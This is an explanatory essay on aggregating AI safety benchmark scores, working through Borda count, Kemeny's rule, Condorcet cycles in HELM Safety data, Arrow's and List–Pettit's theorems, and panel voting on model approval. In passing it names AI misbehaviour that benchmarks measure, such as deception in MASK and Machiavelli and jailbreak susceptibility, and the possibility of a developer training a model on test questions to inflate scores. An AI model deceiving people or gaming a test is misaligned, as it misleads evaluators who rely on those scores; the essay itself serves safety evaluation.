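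Counting only wins also makes a tiny difference count as much as a large one. Of the 125 untied comparisons in the CAIS table, 11 have a margin of less than one point, including DeepSeek's win over Mistral on Agent Red Teaming by 90.9 to 90.91. An evaluator could ignore any difference of less than five points. Opus would then beat GPT-5.5 by two tests to one, winning on virology and HLE and losing on MASK. But five points may be a large difference on Machiavelli and a small one on virology, so choosing the cut-offs requires some of the knowledge about scales that voting rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

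Voting rules also do not remove the need to choose weights. Giving each test one vote weights them all equally, and Gordienko and colleagues note in *Beyond Arrow* that an evaluator can give a metric more weight by repeating its ranking. If virology counted twice, Opus would beat GPT-5.5 by 4–3 under pairwise majority, but the two would tie under Borda count, with rank sums of 17 each. If it counted three times, Opus would win under both rules.

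### Kemeny's rule

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 to choose the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. The evaluator considers every possible ranking $\pi$ of the models, and for each one counts the pairs that each metric puts in the opposite order:

$$D(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} d(\pi, r_j)$$

Here $d(\pi, r_j)$ is the number of pairs on which $\pi$ and the ranking by metric $j$ disagree. The ranking with the smallest total wins.

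Seven models have 5,040 possible rankings, but searching them all is unnecessary when pairwise majority produces a consistent order. That order has the fewest total disagreements with the metrics, counted over every pair of models. On each pair it contradicts only the metrics in the minority, and any ranking must contradict at least that many.

On the CAIS table, the lowest total is 27 disagreements out of 125. Two rankings reach it, one of which is the Borda order, and they differ only in whether GPT-5.5 or Opus comes first. The order by average score has 29 disagreements, because it puts GLM ahead of Gemini.

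Kemeny's rule uses the size of each majority, so it penalizes a ranking more for contradicting a 5–1 result than a 4–2 result. It still ignores how far apart the scores are. It is also hard to compute when there are many models, since 20 models have more than two quintillion possible rankings, though some algorithms can avoid checking them all.

### A cycle in the HELM Safety scores

Pairwise majority sometimes gives no ranking at all. The HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute gave its graders contain an example. Higher is safer:

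| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
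| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The suite includes BBQ, which measures social bias, XSTest, which also penalises needless refusals, and HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. It also includes SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb. Kaiyom and colleagues chose this test as a minimum standard for safety. AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful replies.

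The cycle involves GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini:

- GLM beats DeepSeek 3–2, on HarmBench, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam.
- DeepSeek beats Gemini 4–1, on everything except HarmBench.
- Gemini beats GLM 3–2, on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest.

Each of the three models loses to another on most of the tests, so an evaluator can't use pairwise majority votes to pick the safest. Each test ranks the models consistently, but a different group of tests makes up the majority in each comparison. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

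Gemini's BBQ score of 0.00 probably reflects a failed test run, but the cycle would occur with any score between 0 and 1. If the true score is 0.96, as the Future of Life Institute recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek beats Gemini 3–2 and Gemini beats GLM 3–2. If the evaluator drops Gemini's score, both wins are 3–1 and the cycle remains. Dropping BBQ for all the models would remove the cycle, because GLM and DeepSeek would then tie 2–2.

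GLM's win over DeepSeek is more fragile because it depends on AnthropicRedTeam, where GLM leads by 0.99 to 0.98. According to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, HELM's version has 995 items, so a difference of 0.01 is about ten items. AIMS also lists the test as saturated, which generally means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. If the two models had tied on this test, there would have been no cycle. The cycle may therefore be partly due to chance, although the rule's result doesn't show this.

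The cycle affects only fifth to seventh place. Qwen beats every other model, followed by GPT-5.5, Opus and Grok in that order, and Mistral loses to all seven. Pairwise majority therefore gives a buyer a clear safest model on HELM Safety, but no clear choice between GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini.

Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the tests. It always selects at least one ranking, but here it selects two. With Gemini's zero included, GLM > DeepSeek > Gemini and DeepSeek > Gemini > GLM each have six disagreements, so GLM is either the safest of the three models or the least safe. Dropping the zero leaves only the ranking with GLM last. Replacing it with 0.96 produces a three-way tie, with a different model first in each ranking.

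Borda count never produces a cycle, because it gives each model a single number. Over all eight models, it ranks GLM ahead of DeepSeek and Gemini, with rank sums of 24.5, 27 and 31.5. This order can change when a model is added to or removed from the table.

### How common cycles are

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They used measures of accuracy and efficiency, such as the share of correct answers, the running time and the length of the output. They report at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects.

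The 90% is the share of subjects in which at least one combination of three metrics and three models produced a cycle. The search covered every set of three metrics from a list of six and every set of three models with the necessary data, up to about 30,000 combinations in most subjects. The figure is therefore not the chance that a typical ranking contains a cycle.

A second experiment gives a better idea of the frequency. The researchers fixed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics in advance, and checked whether pairwise majority ranked each set of models consistently in each subject. It did so in 93.7% of nearly 200,000 cases. (The failures include some in which ties, rather than a cycle, made the results inconsistent.) With three metrics, consistency depended heavily on the number of models:

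| Number of models | Consistent on HELM MMLU | Consistent if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

Real metrics agree more than random rankings do, so they produce fewer cycles. Three accuracy metrics always gave a consistent ranking, but combining one accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics gave one in only 80.8% of cases.

These figures may not apply to safety metrics. Four of the six metrics in the second experiment were slightly different ways of marking the same answers, whereas safety tests often measure different things. On the Future of Life Institute's sheets, pairwise majority produces no cycle among the seven models with full CAIS scores, or among the eight models on AIR-Bench's four domains or TrustLLM's six dimensions. HELM Safety produces only one cycle. Four tables are too few to estimate how often cycles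 occur. TrustLLM has no cycle but doesn't give a full ranking either, because GPT-5.5 ties with both Gemini and Grok, even though Gemini beats Grok on four dimensions to two.

Finding a winner is easier than finding a full ranking. *Beyond Arrow* also compares seven simpler models on 80 machine learning datasets from OpenML, using accuracy, training time and testing time. Only 40 of the 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, but one model beat all the others on 61.

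When there is no winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choosing among them based on the application's needs. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the other 19 OpenML datasets. On the CAIS table it would leave GPT-5.5 and Opus, and a buyer could then ask whether virology matters more than attacks on agents. That seems more useful than breaking the tie with a rule nobody has a strong reason to prefer.

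Even a consistent majority ranking can be unstable. For the cases on HELM MMLU where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent ranking, the researchers recalculated the scores on random resamples of the questions. The winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### HELM's move back to the mean

Since at least 2012, researchers have treated benchmarking as a problem of finding a consensus among rankings, and interest grew as they became dissatisfied with averages. As Zhang and Hardt recount, Colombo and colleagues proposed a method based on Kemeny's rule in 2022 for tasks scored on different scales. *Vote'n'Rank* offered eight voting procedures the same year. MTEB, which tests models that convert text into numbers for uses such as search, has since adopted Borda count.

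HELM was the best-known benchmark to rank models by mean win rate. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko et al.), HELM's designers chose this rule because its tests used different metrics, and averaging metrics with different scales is a problem. In 2025, however, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score. Its makers said that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and can change too much when scores vary slightly.

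Since its launch in November 2024, HELM Safety had converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and taken their mean. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, also reported mean scores on its Arabic leaderboard, which combines seven benchmarks, including one that tests safety. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so another change of rule seems unlikely.

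The complaint about small variations applies strongly to safety tests on which most models do well. All eight models score between 0.89 and 0.99 on AnthropicRedTeam, but ranking still orders them from first to last. Under the mean, a 0.01 difference on one of five tests changes the composite by only 0.002.

But the mean is much more vulnerable to a single wrong score. If Gemini's BBQ score should have been 0.96 rather than 0.00, correcting it would lift Gemini from seventh to fourth place by mean score, but only to sixth by Borda count. Mean win rate is also harder to game by training on the test questions. An evaluator who trusts the scores should probably still prefer a cardinal rule, such as the mean, because the size of a gap like the one on virology matters for safety. If the two kinds of rule pick different winners, the tests with the largest gaps are the ones to check first.

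## Arrow's theorem and its premises

Under Borda count, a third model can change the order of two others. Pairwise majority avoids this but sometimes produces a cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinal rule can avoid both problems without having some other defect. He was studying how a society could rank its options from its citizens' preferences, but the proof also applies to metrics that rank AI models.

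### The theorem

Suppose a rule turns the rankings from two or more metrics into one overall ranking of three or more models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might expect a rule to meet. For safety metrics, they are:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a verdict for every possible combination of rankings.
- Consistent ranking: the verdict compares every pair of models, with ties allowed, and is transitive. If A is at least as safe as B, and B at least as safe as C, then A is at least as safe as C.
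- Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks A safer than B, so does the verdict.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the order of A and B in the verdict depends only on how each metric compares A with B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single metric always prevails. A metric is a dictator if, whenever it ranks one model safer than another, the verdict does too, whatever the other metrics show.

Arrow's theorem is that no ordinal rule meets all five. The ordinal rules described so far each break at least one:

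| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Consistent ranking |
| Borda count | IIA |
| Kemeny's rule | IIA |
| Strict priority for one metric | Non-dictatorship |

The problem disappears with only two models, because a majority vote between them can't produce a cycle and no third model can affect the result. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to how scientists choose between theories. He considered avoiding the problem by limiting the choice to two theories, but rejected this because scientists often compare more. A buyer with two finalists could safely use a majority vote, but would first need some other way to choose those finalists.

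### A sketch of the proof

The proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. A group of metrics is decisive if the verdict ranks one model above another whenever every metric in the group does, regardless of the other metrics. By weak Pareto, the set of all metrics is decisive. The proof shrinks this set to a single decisive metric, which is the dictator.

The first step shows that a group of metrics that settles the order of one pair of models settles the order of every pair. Suppose the verdict ranks A above B when all the metrics in group G do so and all the others rank B above A. Add a third model, C, and let every metric in G rank the models A, B, C from safest to least safe, while every other metric puts B first, with A and C in any order. The verdict ranks A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because every metric does, so by transitivity it ranks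 A above C. But only the metrics in G had to rank A above C, and by IIA the position of B cannot affect the order of A and C. So the verdict ranks A above C whenever every metric in G does, however the other metrics rank them. A similar argument, with C placed above A, shows that the verdict ranks C above B whenever every metric in G does. Repeating these arguments extends the result to every pair, so G is decisive.

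The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more metrics always contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts and suppose the rankings are as follows:

| Metrics | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of G | A | B | C |
| Second part of G | B | C | A |
| All other metrics | C | A | B |

Every metric in G ranks B above C, so the verdict does too. If the verdict also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part of G and disagrees with all the other metrics, so by the first step that part is decisive. If the verdict does not rank A above C, it must rank B above A, because it ranks B above C. Only the second part of G ranks B above A, so that part is decisive.

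With six metrics, at most five such splits leave a single decisive metric, which is a dictator. The table in the second step has the same pattern as a Condorcet cycle. Universal domain matters because it requires the rule to handle rankings like these.

### Pareto and consistent rankings

Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up. GPT-5.5 is safer than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all six CAIS tests, so an evaluator who ranked DeepSeek safer would need evidence from outside the table, such as signs that a developer had trained its model on the test questions. Pass/fail verdicts break the condition harmlessly. For example, a ceiling of 60 on every test fails both models, so the verdict treats them as equal.

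The main reason to want a consistent ranking is that without one, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can determine the winner. In the HELM Safety cycle, GLM 5.1 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro, which beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beats GLM. An evaluator who first compares GLM with DeepSeek, and then the winner with Gemini, will choose Gemini. Starting with DeepSeek and Gemini leads to GLM, and starting with GLM and Gemini leads to DeepSeek.

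One could relax the condition slightly by requiring only "beats", not "ties with", to be transitive. A could then tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this helps very little. If the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, some group of metrics must determine the verdict on any two models that they all rank the same way, and each metric in the group can veto a verdict that ranks two models in the opposite order. If all six CAIS tests had vetoes, the verdict would rank only 3 of the 21 pairs of models and tie the other 18.

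Asking only for the best model instead of a full ranking does not help much either. Okasha notes that similar impossibility results return once choices from different sets of options must be consistent with each other in reasonable ways.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Borda count violates IIA on the CAIS table. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, five models remain, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tie with rank sums of 13. Adding Gemini back puts GPT-5.5 ahead, with a rank sum of 14 to Opus 4.7's 15, although neither model's scores have changed.

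Gemini beats both GPT-5.5 and Opus on TextQuests, which adds one to each of their rank sums. On Machiavelli it scores 55.7, between GPT-5.5's 52.0 and Opus's 56.0, so it pushes only Opus down a place. If Gemini had scored 56.1, Opus and GPT-5.5 would have tied with rank sums of 14. GPT-5.5 therefore ranks as safer than Opus only because of a 0.4-point difference in how much Gemini deceives characters in text games.

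Gordienko and colleagues found such effects in HELM's MMLU results. For world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, running time and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects, but that share isn't the chance that a given new model will cause one.

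These examples explain why IIA appeals to people who use verdicts. A hospital that chose Opus over GPT-5.5 last month should not have to reconsider that choice because Google released a new model. IIA is also connected to manipulation through the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on dishonest voting.

The main reply is that the other models may be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. IIA requires the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in 2000 to ignore voters' views of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. But a voter who ranks several candidates between Gore and Bush may well have a strong preference between the two. Similarly, if ten models fall between two others on a safety test, the gap between those two is probably large by the standards of current models.

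This is a good argument when only ranks are available. On the CAIS table, though, Borda count gives Opus's large lead on virology less weight than GPT-5.5's small lead on Machiavelli. Here the other models are a poor guide to the size of the gaps, and the evaluator already has the scores. An evaluator who still wants to use other models to measure gaps could fix a reference panel in advance and score each new model by the share of the panel it beats. Later releases would then not change the order of two existing models.

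### Universal domain and single-peaked rankings

The case for universal domain is that evaluators normally choose a rule before they see the results it will combine, and nobody knows how next year's models will score. Gordienko and colleagues reject the condition for benchmarks because metrics behave in systematic ways. For instance, more accurate models may tend to be slower. If some combinations of rankings never occur, the rule doesn't need to handle them.

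The best-known restriction of this kind is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can stand in a line such that each metric has a favourite somewhere on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 fit this pattern:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
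| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Length of output | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

The line runs from the November version of GPT-4 through the June version to GPT-3.5. Each metric ranks a different model first, but the June version beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking. Suppose the metrics are ordered from left to right by where their top-ranked models stand on the line. The middle metric's top-ranked model beats any model to its left, because the middle metric and every metric after it rank it higher, and together they are a majority. By the same argument, it beats any model to its right, so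 it comes first. Removing it and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM MMLU. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Almost all the combinations that used only accuracy metrics met this condition (411 of 415), as one would expect of metrics that are near-duplicates. Of the 3,071 combinations that included running time or output length, 1,015 (33%) met it. Larger sets of models and metrics were less likely to do so.

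Safety metrics would have this structure if they all depended on one trait, such as caution. The most cautious models would score best on HarmBench, while models nearer the middle would score best on XSTest, which also penalises needless refusals. If three models fit on a line, the middle one can never rank last of the three. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 don't fit on a line in the CAIS table, because each ranks last of the three on at least one test: Opus on Machiavelli, GPT-5.5 on virology and TextQuests, and Grok on the other three.

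Even tests that measure only refusal can disagree about which model refuses least. In the AIR-Bench scores that the Future of Life Institute gave its graders, among Opus, Grok and Gemini, Opus refuses least often on system and operational risks, Grok on content safety, and Gemini on legal and rights-related risks, so caution does not seem to be a single trait. Some of these gaps are small (Gemini scores 0.85 on the legal domain and Grok 0.89), and measurement error could explain part of the pattern.

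Single-peakedness is sufficient for a consistent majority ranking but not necessary. The CAIS table and AIR-Bench contain no cycles, even though neither is single-peaked. Only four of Gordienko and colleagues' 80 OpenML datasets satisfied single-peakedness or either of two similar conditions, but ten times as many gave a consistent ranking. Safety metrics will probably often avoid cycles in practice, but without any structure that would let an evaluator guarantee this in advance.

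### Dictatorship and catastrophic harm

A test is a dictator in Arrow's sense only if its ranking prevails for every possible table of scores. HLE miscalibration agrees with the pairwise majority on 19 of the 20 pairs of CAIS models that the vote doesn't tie, but it isn't a dictator, because the other five tests could outvote it if the scores were different.

"Dictator" is a loaded word for a metric, since fairness doesn't require giving tests equal influence. An evaluator may think that help with a pandemic virus is so much worse than overconfidence that virology should always come first. Okasha discusses a similar view in science. A strict empiricist might always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain noise, so the theory with the best fit has often fitted the noise.

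The same objection applies to virology scores, where Opus's 1.6-point lead over Grok would decide the verdict. Someone worried about pandemics could reasonably want a 40-point gap on virology to override everything else and a 1.6-point gap to count for little. An ordinal rule can't do this, because it treats the two gaps alike unless other models fall between them. The case for a dominant metric is therefore stronger when the rule uses scores and gives that metric a heavy weight or a threshold.

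### Why scores alone are not enough

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that discard scores, and safety metrics usually come with scores. But in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that using cardinal scores does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless one can compare them across metrics.

Suppose each metric's unit and zero point are arbitrary. An evaluator may then replace the scores $s_{ij}$ on metric $j$ with

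$$s'_{ij} = a_j s_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

and choose $a_j$ and $b_j$ separately for each metric, without changing the verdict. On virology, Opus scores 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 84.0. Multiplying by 0.0024 and adding 42.2 turns these into 42.3 and 42.4. Any gap can become any other gap in the same direction. If IIA also holds, in the sense that only the two models' own scores can affect their order, the verdict can depend only on which of them does better on each metric. The sizes of the gaps no longer matter, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

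Different rules need different kinds of comparison. A weighted sum makes sense if an evaluator can say how many points on MASK are worth one on virology, even if the zero points are arbitrary. A worst-case rule instead needs comparisons of levels, such as a judgement that 60 on virology is as bad as 84 on Agent Red Teaming. Okasha points out that percentage changes on ratio scales, which have a true zero, can be compared even when their units cannot, and that this is enough to escape the theorem if no score is negative. The geometric mean relies on such comparisons.

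The CAIS average formally escapes the theorem because it treats all six scores as plain numbers out of 100. However, Okasha warns that a comparison can be technically meaningful yet pointless. Opus's 17.1 on MASK is lower than its 20.8 on TextQuests, but we can't conclude that its lying is less serious than its cruelty in games without knowing how much harm each score represents. Estimates of expected harm could provide that information, as could explicit judgements about how to trade one harm against another.

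Grades are a less demanding option. If every metric grades models on a shared scale, such as low, medium, high and critical, the evaluator can rank models by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover grading. A median would let several low grades hide a critical one, so a safety evaluator might prefer to use the worst grade, which also meets the restated conditions. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard worked roughly this way. However, the grades must mean the same thing on every metric. If "high" is a much stricter standard for persuasion than for biological weapons, the two grades are not comparable even though they share a label.

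### A parallel dispute about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued over the same premises. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for combining these criteria. Two scientists could therefore weight them differently and both be rational. Okasha treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates, and concluded that no algorithm is acceptable if Arrow's conditions apply.

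Like Sen, Okasha avoided Arrow's result by using more information than rankings contain. His example was Bayesian inference, which scores each theory by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. The sizes of these probabilities carry information that a ranking would lose. But many other formulas would also meet Arrow's conditions, and without a further argument for one of them, we are left with Kuhn's view that no single formula is the right one. Similarly, once safety evaluators accept that scores are comparable, Arrow's theorem no longer rules out a composite, but they still have to choose among countless sets of weights.

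Michael Morreau replied that universal domain is the wrong assumption for many choices between theories, including Kuhn's own example of Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. Whether one theory is simpler than another is fixed, unlike a voter's preference between candidates, so the criteria can rank a given pair of rivals in only a few ways. This reply works well for a finished table of safety scores because, apart from measurement error, the virology test can rank the seven CAIS models in only one way. It works less well for a standing benchmark, whose rule has to handle models that don't exist yet.

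Some versions of the theorem apply to a single table. They replace IIA with neutrality, which requires the verdict to treat two pairs of models alike if both pairs show the same pattern of wins and losses across the metrics. The CAIS table shows why a safety evaluator should reject neutrality. Opus beats both Grok and Gemini on the same four tests and loses to both on Machiavelli and TextQuests. Under neutrality, a verdict that ranks Opus above Gemini must also rank it above Grok. But Opus leads Gemini by 57.2 points on virology and Grok by only 1.6. Someone who cared only about virology and TextQuests, and equally about both, would sensibly rank Grok first, Opus second and Gemini third.

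Jacob Stegenga argued in 2013 that Arrow's theorem also limits how scientists can combine results from different kinds of study. Safety evaluators face a similar problem, since they might have benchmark scores, red-team reports and records of real incidents, with no common scale. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 that pieces of evidence bear on hypotheses jointly, which restricts the possible combinations enough to block Stegenga's argument. It isn't obvious that their reply applies to safety, since a model's honesty may place few limits on how it handles virology questions.

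Stegenga, in another paper called *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015), also disputed Okasha's solution, arguing that Sen's strategy of adding information is not compelling for scientific theories. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that the problem is one of information, but denies that it lies in the rule's inputs. Okasha has published a reply to Morreau and Stegenga. More recently, *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a shared vocabulary of grades for judging theories on each criterion, and Boyer Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) takes up a similar idea. Stegenga's doubt seems too pessimistic for some safety metrics, because harms such as legal costs have a common unit. It is more persuasive for a metric like calibration error, which nobody has convincingly converted into harm.

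### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that a conflict exists but not how large it is. To measure its size, Zhang and Hardt compared a benchmark's diversity, or how much the model rankings differ between its tests, with its sensitivity to changes they considered irrelevant.

Their measure of diversity starts from each model's rank sum $R_i$ over $n$ tests. If the tests agree, the rank sums of the $m$ models are far apart. If the tests disagree, good and bad ranks cancel and the sums are close together. With $\bar{R}$ as the average rank sum, diversity is

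$$D = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

A value of 0 means every test ranks the models identically. On the CAIS table, the sum of squares is 447.5, which gives a diversity of 0.56. Six unrelated rankings would give about 0.83 on average, so the CAIS tests agree somewhat, but not closely.

For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by taking the top 20% of models and searching for the set of weaker models that would most disturb their order when added. This tests IIA directly. For cardinal benchmarks, they imagined replacing some of each test's answer labels with random ones, and searched for the proportions that would change the ranking most. Three of the seven cardinal benchmarks show the range of results:

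| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs reversed was 0.96 for the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for the 11 ordinal ones. In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, the added models could move one of the leaders by at least half the length of the leading group. The trade-off is weaker for individual models, since one of GLUE's 87 models could still move about 62 places even though its tests mostly agree.

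In Zhang and Hardt's cardinal result, random labels pull every model's score towards chance and shrink all the gaps on a test by the same factor. In an average, this is equivalent to cutting the test's weight. Their search could cut some weights to a hundredth of others, or less, which is hardly an irrelevant change if the test measures help with a virus. Their measure is better understood as showing how far extreme weights can alter a ranking. When they required every test to keep at least half of its labels, OpenLLM's share of reversed pairs fell from 54% to 13%.

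Later work has disputed these implications. Gordienko and colleagues reply that if the rankings have the right structure, pairwise majority can be both consistent and independent of other models, even when each metric ranks a different model first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) seems to contradict the trade-off altogether. It estimates that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. *Position* (2026) cautions that adding tasks isn't enough to make a ranking stable, because tasks in the same benchmark often share data sources and design choices.

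These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. A wider range of tasks gives a better estimate of a model's average performance across all such tasks, since luck on one kind of task matters less. It also gives the evaluator more room to change the ranking by changing the weights. Averaging many agent tasks makes sense if they are roughly interchangeable samples of one ability, but virology refusal and honesty under pressure are different properties.

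An evaluator could make a safety ranking more stable by dropping the tests whose rankings differ from the others. On the CAIS table, the evaluator would first drop TextQuests, the only test on which Grok is safest. This would steady the ranking by leaving out the harm that TextQuests measures. *Metritocracy* (2025) offers a more careful way to shorten a benchmark, which is to find a small set of metrics that still represents any sufficiently large group of metrics that all place the same model near the top. This method protects only large groups, so it could still drop a single test of a catastrophic harm unless the evaluator decided to keep it.

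## Combining judges as well as metrics

A panel, board or group of auditors often reviews the metric results to reach a verdict, and its members may disagree about what the results show or how good they need to be. The verdict then has to combine their judgements as well as the scores, and this can go wrong even when each member reasons consistently.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if it passes on three criteria: virology refusal, resistance to attacks on agents, and honesty under pressure. Three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Cara, apply this standard to Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the CAIS table, where lower is safer. They agree on the scores but set different ceilings:

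| Evaluator | Virology refusal (42.3) | Agent Red Teaming (44.5) | MASK (17.1) | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fail (ceiling 40) | Pass (50) | Pass (20) | No |
| Ben | Pass (50) | Fail (40) | Pass (20) | No |
| Cara | Pass (50) | Pass (50) | Fail (15) | No |
| Majority | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

The model passes all three criteria if the panel votes on each one, so the regulator approves it, but all three evaluators judge it unsafe if they vote on the model as a whole. Researchers call this conflict the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described it in courts, where several judges can vote either on each legal question in a case or on who should win.

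In this example, voting on each criterion has the same effect as using the middle of the three ceilings on each test, which gives 50, 50 and 20. That standard is more lenient than Ana's, Ben's or Cara's, so the panel would apply a rule that none of its members accepts.

### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns yes-or-no judgements on connected statements instead of rankings. It applies to two or more evaluators who judge at least two separate criteria and whether the model meets both. They asked for a procedure with these properties:

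- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgements, as long as each evaluator's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it depends only on which sets of judgements the evaluators hold, not on who holds which.
- Systematicity: the panel's judgement on a statement depends only on the evaluators' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- Rational output: the panel accepts each statement or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

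No procedure has all four. Suppose there are two criteria, P and Q. Ana thinks the model meets both, Ben thinks it meets only P, and Cara thinks it meets only Q. Two evaluators accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the panel to treat statements with equal support the same way, so it must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel accepts none, it must accept their negations, "not P", "not Q" and "both", which are also contradictory.

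The same argument works for any larger odd number of evaluators. Adding evaluators in pairs, one who accepts both criteria and one who accepts neither, keeps the three counts equal. With an even number, half the panel might accept P and half reject it. P and "not P" would then have equal support, so the panel would have to accept both or neither.

Panels can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. Letting a lead evaluator decide everything violates anonymity. Voting on the criteria and deducing the conclusion from the results violates systematicity, because the panel then ignores its members' opinions on the conclusion.

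A panel can also leave some questions open. Suppose seven evaluators judge a model on three criteria, and the panel accepts a statement only if at least six of them do. The panel can never conclude that the model passes all three criteria but is unsafe. To do so, it would have to accept four statements, one for each criterion and one saying the model is unsafe. At most one evaluator could dissent from each, so at least three evaluators would have to contradict themselves by accepting all four. But the panel would often reach no judgement, and someone would still have to decide whether to release the model.

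### Voting on the criteria or on the conclusion

Voting on the criteria gives the panel reasons for its decision. If Ana, Ben and Cara vote only on the conclusion, they block Opus 4.7, but there is no criterion that most of them think it fails. Anthropic could reasonably ask what to fix, and the panel would have no agreed answer.

When a model must pass every criterion to count as safe, voting on the conclusion is more cautious than voting on each criterion. If two of the three evaluators call a model safe, both have passed it on every criterion, so a vote on the criteria would pass it too. The two procedures can therefore disagree only when the criteria vote approves a model that the conclusion vote blocks.

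The downside of that caution depends on how often evaluators make mistakes. Suppose each criterion has a correct answer, and each of three evaluators independently gets it right 90% of the time. A dangerous model here is one that truly fails exactly one of the three criteria.

| Procedure | Safe models wrongly blocked | Dangerous models wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each criterion | 8% | 2.6% |
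| Majority vote on the conclusion | 18% | 1.9% |

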